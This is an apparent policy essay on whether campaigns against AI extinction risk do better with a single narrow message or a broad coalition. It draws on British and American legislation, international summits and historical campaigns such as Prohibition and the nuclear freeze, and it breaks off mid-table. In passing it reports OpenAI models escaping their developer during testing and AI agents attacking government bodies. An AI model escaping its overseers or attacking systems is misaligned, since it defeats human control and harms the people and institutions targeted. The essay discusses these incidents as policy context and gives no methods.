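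In a comparison of nine British campaigns, ControlAI's was among the fastest, gaining about 94 signatories a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45, although Parliament had accepted a net zero target before Zero Hour started. The comparison favours ControlAI in one respect, because Zero Hour asked for support for a particular bill, while ControlAI's statement left the details of the regulation open.

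Most of the doubts García Martínez heard were about whether the danger was real or manageable. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and a parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks. A longer list of AI risks would not have answered either of them. The comparison with social media was more useful, because some parliamentarians had seen social media harm people in ways nobody planned for and concluded that governments should think ahead. Others drew the opposite lesson and asked how anyone could manage superintelligence after failing to remove videos of suicides from the internet. So present harms came up as comparisons even in briefings about extinction.

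ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signed by 125 politicians, cites experts' warning about extinction and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. The signatories' own claim is that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". A parliamentarian could agree with all of this and privately doubt that AI will kill anyone. Labour members could also sign without opposing their party, since the promise was their own government's. Getting 125 politicians to sign a statement that mentions extinction is a real achievement, but the signatures don't show how many of them expect it to happen.

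### From extinction to national security

ControlAI's supporters asked for much more in September 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

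The bill's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention extinction. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes it as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Sobel used similar language in the parts of his speech that Out-Law quotes. He warned of a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize critical infrastructure, and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

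The campaign still spoke of extinction. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports it, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that every state has an interest in a ban, and wrote that superintelligence could "extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026). But a drafter has good reasons to leave the word out of a bill. A court must be able to decide whether a company has broken the law before any extinction happens. Nobody in government is responsible for extinction either, whereas national security has ministers, budgets and a long record of emergency powers.

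This is still a single-risk message, because Sobel warned only about the loss of control. ControlAI kept to one danger, while its supporters described it in terms their colleagues already used. A weakness of the definition is that officials would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it, which is presumably why the bill also covers "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that could help to create such a system.

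Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. By May, 93 people at Westminster had backed ControlAI's much milder statement. If everyone who signed the letter was among them, about three-quarters of those 93 had moved from wanting regulation to wanting a ban.

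That would be remarkable, because campaigns usually lose most of their supporters when they make drastic demands. But the lists may contain different people, and OpenAI's escaped models had made headlines in between. Former ministers are also freer to sign such a letter than current ones, who would have to resign or change the government's position.

### The government finds its own easier items

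The government said the bill was not the right approach. It also rejected a proposal for a "kill switch", a legal power to turn off dangerous AI in an emergency. Sobel had proposed a similar power in March, in the amendment he wrote, with ControlAI's help, to a cyber security bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that threatened large-scale disruption to infrastructure, national security or human life. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government objected that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere.

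A minister could believe everything in ControlAI's briefing and still make that objection, because it concerns where the companies are based. A campaigner can answer it only by showing that other countries would act too. ControlAI's solution is a treaty, but Britain can't sign one by itself.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended his refusal to legislate by claiming at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Breese (2026) points out in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that a developer who trains on unlicensed material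 risks a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from a prohibition.

The minister, Narayan, used copyright, an artists' cause, as a reason not to pass a law about superintelligence. Advocates of message discipline fear this sort of substitution. But ControlAI hadn't brought up copyright. It was an easy issue for Narayan to raise because Parliament had recently spent months arguing about it. A campaign that leaves other issues out of its leaflets can't stop a minister from raising them in reply.

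Zac Goldsmith, a peer who signed the letter to Burnham, got a vaguer reply. On the day of the letter, he submitted a written question asking what talks the government was having on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doesn't use the word "superintelligent". It describes cooperation between national testing institutes and restates the policy that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". That policy suits a biased hiring tool, which does harm when an employer uses it, but is much less useful against a system that escapes from its developer during testing, before it has any users.

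In October the government acted on cyber security. On the 12th it announced that it would consider strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at ways of reporting near misses. A week later it tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose is to work out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece by Smith (2026), describes a far bigger change, in which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused.

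Both descriptions could be accurate, because officials need access to a company to understand an incident, and the later regulations will decide how much access they get. Smith worries that Parliament had only one real chance to examine the powers. She also fears that companies will delay their models in Britain, and cites research finding that they had already delayed or withheld 7% of releases there compared with the United States.

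British lawmakers heard a narrow message, but the government still chose a related problem that was easier to legislate on. ControlAI didn't ask for the clause, though it may help people who fear extinction, since an inspector who investigates a cyberattack by an AI system would learn a good deal about losing control of one. A list of risks may let politicians pick the easy items, as some argue, but they can also turn to an easier problem when they hear about only one risk.

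A broader message was no more successful that autumn. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats AI posed to human rights. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Sobel also supported this, and that Britain still had no comprehensive AI law despite years of promises. A narrow demand and a broad one both failed in the same month, so the obstacle was probably something other than the number of risks. Ministers wanted growth, and Britain depends on American companies for the best models.

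### What moved the prime minister

At the end of November, Burnham sounded much more like ControlAI. He told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" where it could improve itself without human direction, and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among the G20 countries. He didn't call for a ban on superintelligence, and the official account of his remarks doesn't mention extinction. At home, he promised to pass the cyber bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Neither that bill nor anything else ControlAI's supporters had proposed had yet become law.

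Burnham had heard about the danger from many people besides ControlAI's supporters. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the government's own AI Security Institute, which thought it possible but not certain that AI would advance faster than people's ability to control it. He had just spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The week before, a cyberattack apparently carried out with AI tools had hobbled the Department for Work and Pensions. Earlier in the autumn, AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

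Any of these might explain his speech even if the briefings had no effect. The record of ministers' meetings is another reason to be cautious about how much influence ControlAI has. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI talks mostly to backbenchers, who can ask questions and introduce bills but don't make government policy.

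The campaign probably sped up Parliament's response. When OpenAI's models escaped in July, more than a hundred politicians had already publicly linked AI with extinction, an MP had written an amendment on emergency shutdowns, and an organisation was able to draft a bill. A campaign that had spent those two years talking about five risks might have had more supporters by then, but a ban would have been less likely to be ready within weeks.

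ControlAI has begun similar work abroad. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and credits its work with leading to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. A hearing is good evidence that legislators are paying more attention to an issue, but it isn't evidence that they will pass a law.

### The vote against freezing state laws

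American campaigners had a much bigger success with a much broader alliance. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Children's charities, musicians, state attorneys general, Republican governors and AI safety groups opposed it. The governors didn't want Washington to take away their powers, and the musicians wanted to keep laws against copying their voices. These groups didn't have to agree about AI, because they all wanted the same clause removed.

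Supporters of the freeze tried to divide its opponents. Senator Ted Cruz offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting singers' voices, a compromise that would have cut the freeze to five years. States could have kept laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided these didn't place an undue burden on AI. Laws on catastrophic risk had no such exemption. If the compromise had worked, the groups with the most popular concerns would have been fairly satisfied, and people worried about extinction would have been left to fight the freeze almost alone.

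The compromise lasted about a day. Opponents argued that its condition about undue burdens would make the exemptions worthless, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the freeze.

The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Cruz himself voted to remove the freeze once he had lost, and other senators probably followed because it could no longer be saved. Many Republicans would have objected to federal limits on states' powers whatever the subject. So the vote isn't evidence that 99 senators were worried about AI, let alone extinction, but it shows that an alliance with many concerns can protect something that people who fear extinction need, in this case states' freedom to regulate the most powerful models.

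The coalition also had an easier job than one campaigning for a new law, because its members only had to agree that they disliked the proposal and didn't have to settle what a law should contain.

Their opponents are still trying to split them. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but said it should spare those on child safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in 2026 by members of both parties, would forbid states to place new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the usual subjects of a law on catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors later proposed to keep any state laws stricter than the federal one, but had not yet published the text.

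If politicians keep exempting child-protection laws from these proposals, children's charities will have less reason to oppose the proposals. People who fear extinction need the alliance more than most of its other members do, which is a problem for anyone hoping to bargain with it.

### Narrow laws in broad company

The defeat of the freeze left states free to legislate, and California acted first. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like a biological weapon, a major crime committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a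 model evading its developer's control.

Two weeks later Newsom signed a separate law, SB 243, on companion chatbots. It requires their makers to have a plan for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. New York also has a law on companion chatbots and a separate one, the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which also concerns catastrophic risk.

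Clauses about chatbots did not replace clauses about loss of control in SB 53, as we might expect if broad politics diluted narrow laws. The law requires companies to consider the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight, which is about as close to the worries of AI safety researchers as a statute has come. Its main addition unrelated to catastrophe was a plan for a public computing cluster, which didn't reduce the duties on companies.

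SB 53 is nevertheless weaker than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors, and SB 53 requires neither. New York also weakened its bill. The version the legislature passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

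The pressure for these cuts came mostly from the industry, which complained about costs and about rules that differed between states, and not from concern about children. That concern didn't protect children's bills from the same treatment. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots. A popular subject seems to help a bill reach the governor's desk, but it doesn't guarantee that a strong version will become law.

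Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented it as a set of common-sense guardrails that would not hinder innovation, and Newsom used similar terms when he signed it. The bill's supporters didn't ask legislators to believe that AI could cause extinction. Its sponsors included Encode, a youth organisation that works on several kinds of harm from AI, and a group concerned with economic security. They could keep the law narrow because each subject had its own bill. A single bill covering everything would have forced them to trade provisions on chatbots against provisions on audits.

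MIRI could reply that this evidence doesn't affect its argument, because a requirement to publish a safety plan is much weaker than a ban. The state laws do fit its prediction that ordinary bargaining weakens a bill, but they don't support the claim that other AI risks cause the weakening.

### When Congress turned to catastrophe

Members of Congress can start with other AI risks and still come to discuss extinction. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI pornography that uses real people's likenesses, and a third about military AI that might refuse to kill on moral grounds. The discussion then "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Min's office. This suggests that talk of smaller risks doesn't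 always push out talk of larger ones, though it was only one meeting and the discussion didn't commit members to any action.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies with the most expensive models to be able to stop them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Years earlier, Lieu had signed a statement about extinction risk, and was then the only sitting legislator anywhere to have done so.

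Yet the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and its rules apply to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's models began their attack inside a test, and one of them was unreleased. This is some of the best evidence for MIRI's view that legislators need to understand the danger in detail. Lawmakers who think of AI as a product will write rules for products, while those who understand the misalignment argument would worry most about a new model during testing, when it is at its most capable and nobody yet knows what it will do.

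Understanding the danger wouldn't have been enough to produce a law. Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stronger bill that would ban superintelligence. Out-Law thought it unlikely to get far while Republicans had a majority in Congress and the president favoured rapid development. Democrats will control the House in the new Congress, but Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

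### Four summits and a widening agenda

Governments have also met to discuss AI at a series of international summits, and the subject grew broader each time.

| Summit | Main themes | Who endorsed the main text | Firmest result on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from the most powerful models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Agreement that "catastrophic" harm was possible |
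| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU | 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't keep below set limits |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs and sustainability | About 60 countries, but not the United States or Britain | No new limits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, skills and access to AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No new limits |

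Delegates at Bletchley discussed misuse and loss of control. In New Delhi, they spent far more time on how poorer countries could get computing power and train their workers. More countries endorsed the final text there, but it was less urgent. Someone who looked only at these two summits might conclude that adding subjects had pushed out discussion of the danger.

The Seoul summit doesn't fit this explanation. The South Korean hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and the summit still produced the firmest promises of the series. The companies' commitments were voluntary, but they went further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, which included no request for companies to stop anything. A broader agenda evidently allowed progress on the gravest risks, at least when the governments in charge wanted it.

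By the time of the Paris summit, the United States and Britain both had new governments. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and immediately revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety. The United States didn't sign the summit's statement because it considered the text too favourable to regulation. Britain didn't sign either, and gave as one of its reasons that the text didn't deal well enough with national security.

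Money and rivalry also mattered. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and he had a national AI company, Mistral, to promote. Weeks before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that nearly matched the best American ones at what seemed a fraction of the cost. Officials who had just learned that China was so close were unlikely to agree to slow down. India had good reason to care about access because it had far less computing power than the United States or China.

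Each host chose an agenda that suited its interests, so the agenda may have widened because governments were losing interest in safety. A February 2025 summit devoted to extinction would probably have disappointed its organisers too, since the United States could have refused to sign that statement as easily as it refused the real one.

Burnham's Manchester Compact will be another test. Its main principle is human control, so it looks narrower than the Paris and New Delhi texts, though it also aims for the public to be confident that AI is "a force for good". Burnham hopes the G20 will sign it in November 2027. But a narrower text won't help much if the country with the leading AI companies rejects guardrails altogether, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

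### What the advertisers chose to say

Campaigns that buy television ads have a strong incentive to find out what works, because mistakes cost them money. In the 2026 midterms, two opposing networks spent heavily on candidates. Leading the Future, with money from the technology industry, wanted light national rules. Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

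Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. That law made him an obvious opponent, but the network's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use to find people to deport. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. In Republican primaries, the network's advertisements praised candidates for supporting Trump. The people paying for these messages cared about AI regulation, but seem to have decided that voters didn't, or that those who did would disagree with them.

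Public First Action talked more about AI, but not about extinction. It promoted Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, as a defender of children online, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as someone who would keep advanced chips away from China. The Future of Life Institute's advertising and its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* also led with harms that people had already felt.

An advertisement succeeds if it gets a friendly candidate elected, even if viewers learn nothing about AI. Someone who donates because of extinction risk can therefore fund a thirty-second advertisement about child safety without contradiction, provided the candidate understands what the donor wants. ControlAI needs a parliamentarian to explain extinction to colleagues, so it has to spend 45 minutes on the subject. But a candidate who wins on child safety will find it easier to justify to voters her support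 for an age limit than a vote to halt the most advanced AI.

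## What single-issue and many-issue campaigns in other causes show

A century ago, the Anti-Saloon League, an American pressure group that wanted to abolish alcohol, judged every politician on that issue alone. It made politicians keep promises that most of their voters cared little about, and it got its ban into the Constitution. The League looks like the best precedent for keeping to a single message, but its choice of allies weakens that case.

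### One question for every politician

The Anti-Saloon League began in 1893 with two older rivals that had also taken up other causes. Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler* describes how Frances Willard, who led the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, embraced vegetarianism and public ownership of utilities, while the Prohibition Party had policies on forests and the post office. The League ignored these issues. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Going Dry*, it didn't mind if a politician drank as long as he voted against the saloons.

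The Anti-Saloon League's strategist, a lawyer named Wayne Wheeler, relied on minorities of voters to decide elections. Suppose two candidates have 45% of the vote each, and the other 10% of voters care only about banning alcohol. Those voters might lose a referendum on a ban badly, but they decide which candidate wins. In Ohio the League opposed 70 sitting legislators and defeated all of them. In 1905 it opposed the governor, Myron Herrick, because he had insisted on changes to a bill that let towns vote to close their saloons. Herrick lost, although every other Republican on the statewide ticket won.

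The Anti-Saloon League spoke in public only about alcohol but worked in private with almost anyone. It helped western populists win a national income tax, because the government had relied on liquor taxes for up to 40% of its revenue and couldn't have afforded a ban without replacing them. It supported votes for women because it expected women to vote against the saloons. The Ku Klux Klan favoured a ban out of hatred for immigrants, while the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, favoured one because it thought drink kept workers docile.

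It was also a conflationary alliance in one respect. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and many supporters assumed they could still drink beer and light wine. The Volstead Act, which enforced the amendment, then set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. Wheeler, the strictest member of the alliance, helped write the act that defined the term, according to EBSCO's biography of him, and he claimed to have written virtually all of it.

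Historians disagree about how much the League's single-mindedness mattered. Ley and Clayton, in *Constitutional Choices*, stress that elections were unusually close between about 1880 and 1920, so the big parties couldn't ignore small groups of voters. Prohibition split both parties, and they used the amendment process to deal with a question that neither wanted to take responsibility for. Szymanski, in *Pathways to prohibition*, credits moderation, arguing that later campaigners, who worked in gradual steps, succeeded more than those of the 1880s. The League asked towns to close their saloons long before it asked the nation to. The First World War helped too, because most big brewers had German names, and Wheeler secretly started a Senate investigation into a German-American group the brewers were funding.

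Campaigning on many issues did not clearly ruin the League's rivals either. The Prohibition Party widened its platform most after its vote had begun to fall, so the extra policies may have been an attempt to stop the decline. A Macmillan history textbook records that the Woman's Christian Temperance Union returned to temperance alone after Willard died, but the League overtook it anyway. Dropping other causes evidently wasn't enough without the League's ability to end a politician's career.

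Campaigners on AI don't have that ability, though they may have more of the voters it requires than they think. In 1888 the Prohibition Party won 2.2% of the national vote, more than double the gap between the two main candidates. In The Argument's 2026 poll, about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI likely and put AI among their top two issues. But churches organised the League's voters every Sunday, whereas the voters in the poll had only answered a survey.

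The League's victory also counts against MIRI's claim that legislators will pass a drastic law only if they "actually get it". Politicians who drank voted for prohibition because they feared losing their seats. That fear was enough to pass the amendment but gave them little reason to enforce it. By 1925 President Coolidge was calling enforcement "far from satisfactory". The Volstead Act also exempted medicinal liquor and sacramental wine, which let one Californian vintner legally sell 14 varieties of communion wine. Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League* reports the historian Thomas Pegram's view that problems the League had ignored, such as organised crime, undermined its influence after 1919. Another single-issue group, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, then helped get the ban repealed in 1933.

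### A freeze that 72% of Americans supported

The nuclear freeze campaign had far more popular support than the League but got much less of what it asked for. It began in 1980 with a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Before then, arms control had been a subject for specialists, who argued about warheads and missile ranges. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) argues that the new demand was powerful because anyone could understand the idea of both sides stopping where they were and then reducing their weapons together.

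According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and more than 2.3 million signed the freeze petitions. That autumn ten states held referendums on a freeze, and voters approved it in nine. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Three weeks later it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. Most Americans wanted a freeze, but few seem to have ranked it above the economy or their party when they voted, and a congressman could satisfy them by supporting a nonbinding resolution.

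The demand for a freeze was simple, but its supporters had different reasons for backing it. The theme of the New York rally, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", paired disarmament with social spending. *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U. S. Society* describes a varied movement looking for a minimal consensus, and says that its common denominator was "inevitably moderate". So the movement's breadth partly explains its single demand, which pacifists, bishops and retired officials could all sign.

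Scholars disagree about the campaign's indirect effects. *Freeze!*, an Arms Control Association review of a history drawing on declassified papers, quotes officials worrying about "the grassroots strength of the nuclear freeze issue" and describes the White House's large effort to counter it. Protesters in Europe opposed both American and Soviet missiles, and in 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side should have any medium-range missiles there. An American official, Richard Burt, told the campaigner Mary Kaldor, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners". According to the History News Network, the administration took up the idea partly to weaken its critics. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished those missiles.

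The historian Lawrence Wittner takes this as evidence that protest changed Reagan's policy. At a Wilson Center event, a former arms control negotiator and a former government historian agreed with him in broad terms but disputed important parts of his account. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright 2024) counts the fight against the MX among the campaign's legislative victories, and Congress eventually limited the number of missiles to 50, half of what Reagan wanted. Cortright ran one of the main groups in the campaign, so he knows it well but also has a reason to rate it highly. The treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign it, and Mikhail Gorbachev didn't take power until 1985.

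The Foreign Policy Association observes that Reagan "took the wind out of the sails" of the nuclear freeze movement by embracing disarmament, and everyone lost sight of the freeze itself. Campaigners who worry that politicians will grant only the easy items on a list usually expect to be offered less than they asked for, but Reagan weakened the movement just as effectively by offering something larger and much less definite. A prime minister who promises that humans will always control AI could weaken a campaign for a ban in the same way.

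### Climate policy with jobs attached

In 2019, American climate campaigners tried combining many issues in the Green New Deal, a proposal to cut emissions and reform health care, housing and wages. Its supporters hoped to win over people who didn't think of themselves as environmentalists, rather than seek a compromise between the leaders of the two parties.

In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested the idea on 2,476 Americans that summer. They used a conjoint experiment, in which each person saw three pairs of randomly assembled climate packages and chose between the packages in each pair. The packages differed in their social programme, economic programme, carbon tax, cost to households, government spending and party sponsors. Because these parts varied independently, the researchers could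 estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a package.

| What the package included | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A job guarantee | +12 |
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 |
| A $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government health insurance | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
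| Energy bills rising by $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 |
| Energy bills rising by $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 |

Each programme's effect is measured against a package without a programme of that type. Every social and economic programme raised support on average, and some raised it most among people the environmental movement had struggled to reach. Health insurance and free tuition, for example, raised support more among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans. But those two lowered support among Republicans, who were indifferent to affordable housing and the minimum wage.

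Two of the researchers overstated this result to policymakers. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) wrote that combining climate and social policy expands support "even among Republicans", but the original paper shows, at best, that the economic programmes didn't clearly put Republicans off.

A job guarantee would gain 12 points, but raising a package's spending from $100 billion to $500 billion a year would lose 9. If the guarantee raised spending by that much, the net gain would be 3 points, assuming the effects are additive.

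The choices also can't show whether more people came to support climate policy. Suppose 100 people would vote for any climate bill. Given two bills that are identical except for a job guarantee, 62 pick the one with the guarantee and 38 pick the other. That is roughly what an effect of 12 points means, yet all 100 supported climate policy from the start. Some people may also have chosen the guarantee because they wanted jobs and didn't care about the climate. Their votes would help a legislator, but not a campaigner who wanted them to understand the danger.

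Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, asked people to rate policies rather than choose between them. In 2021 they divided 2,521 Americans into five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone, and the other four rated the same policies with something added. The study scored support from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

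| Added to the climate policies | Change in average support | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | Nobody, measurably |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | Nobody, measurably |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | Conservatives turned against it, and liberals didn't gain |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | Liberals turned against it, and conservatives didn't gain |

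None of the additions raised support. Better roads are popular across parties, so adding them should have helped if people judged a package by adding up what they liked in it. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to the part they dislike than to the part they like. If so, an addition meant to please one side can drive away the other without winning anyone over.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Redistribution in the later one included cash payments, public health insurance and unionised clean energy jobs, which resemble the programmes that did well in the earlier one, and including it neither raised nor lowered support. Someone who already strongly supports a climate bill can't rate it higher when a job guarantee is added, but she can still choose it over another bill. The ratings are the better guide for a campaign that wants more supporters,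 while the choices are more useful to a party deciding which of two bills to propose.

Both experiments changed the policy itself. Campaigners who only change the reasons they give for a policy may achieve even less. Bernauer and McGrath (2016) found that justifying climate policy by its benefits for jobs, health and communities, instead of by the risks of climate change, was unlikely to increase support much. Their study is closer to the case of an AI campaigner who asks for the same safety law but talks about jobs.

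An added policy seems more promising when it makes up for harm caused by the main one. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* cites a growing body of research showing that packages combining costly and compensating measures won support across ideological groups. Retraining coal miners, for example, compensates people whom climate policy would hurt, while free college tuition is a separate cause. A campaign to halt advanced AI might likewise have to offer something to the workers and towns that depend on building it.

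Legislators may also combine policies to win a particular colleague's vote, a reason that surveys of the public don't capture. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 put record sums into clean energy and included provisions for oil and gas producers. Marshall and colleagues note that the oil and gas provisions were meant to win over moderate Democrats such as Senator Joe Manchin. The climate measures stayed in the act, but it passed with no Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean energy tax credits.

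### The Sierra Club's wider agenda

An organisation can broaden what it stands for as well as the laws it asks for. The Sierra Club, one of America's oldest environmental groups, has argued for decades about whether to do this. In 1998 its members voted by about 60% to 40% to stay neutral on immigration. During Trump's first term, when the club was receiving a lot of donations, its leaders took up racial justice, labour rights and immigrants' rights alongside conservation.

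The New York Times reported that by late 2025 the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it had counted in 2019, and had laid off staff three times since 2022. Critics blamed the wider agenda, but the club's leaders stood by it. They have long argued that protecting nature and protecting people from injustice belong together, because pollution often harms poor and non-white communities most.

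The timing fits the critics' explanation, but it fits others too. Many people joined progressive groups to oppose Trump and would probably have drifted away after he left office in 2021 whatever the club had done. The club also had bitter disputes over its management, and its board dismissed its executive director in August 2025. A better test of whether the agenda was to blame would compare the club with environmental groups that had the same surge of donations and stayed narrow. The case is still a warning for an AI organisation with a loyal membership, because members who paid for the old agenda may not want the new one, and they can leave faster than new supporters arrive.

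### From one girl's death to the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell was 14 when she killed herself in November 2017, after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father began speaking publicly about it in January 2019. In 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and a year later Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. The act covers far more than self-harm. It makes companies deal with terrorism, fraud and child abuse on their services, and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

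Molly's death and her father's campaign gave ministers a strong reason to press on through several changes of prime minister, but the broad design of the law came from elsewhere and was ready when people wanted it. The government had published a strategy on internet safety the month before she died, and by May 2018 it had promised to legislate. Academics had already worked out the central idea, a legal duty of care for online platforms. This history complicates the claim, made by some advocates of a broad approach to AI, that the case proves one vivid harm can get a wide system of regulation passed.

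The act also became narrower as it went through Parliament. An earlier version would have made the largest platforms address some material that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics called this censorship, and in November 2022 the government dropped it but kept the duties to protect children from similar material. So the public's anger protected the parts of the law closest to what had happened to Molly and did much less for the rest. An AI law that began with a teenager's chatbot might keep its rules for children's products but lose those for models that no customer has used yet.

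Disputes over the act continued after it passed. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament kept it. In January 2025, Molly's father complained to the prime minister that Britain was going backwards on online safety. When people used Grok to make sexualised images, ministers found gaps in how the act covered chatbots and had to extend it. Being able to extend a broad framework in this way is a good argument for having one, but someone still has to push for each extension.

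Even a vivid harm and broad public support don't always lead to a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. A large majority of the public supported extending background checks on gun buyers, but four months after the shooting only 54 senators voted to do so, six short of the 60 needed. The outcome probably differed from Britain's because of who opposed the law and how much the legislature's rules helped them.

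### When an added issue helps

Taken together, these campaigns don't favour either side of the argument about AI. The League was narrow and won, but the freeze was nearly as narrow and mostly lost. The campaigns do suggest some conditions under which adding an issue is likely to help.

| Campaign | Public message | Allies | What happened to the main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
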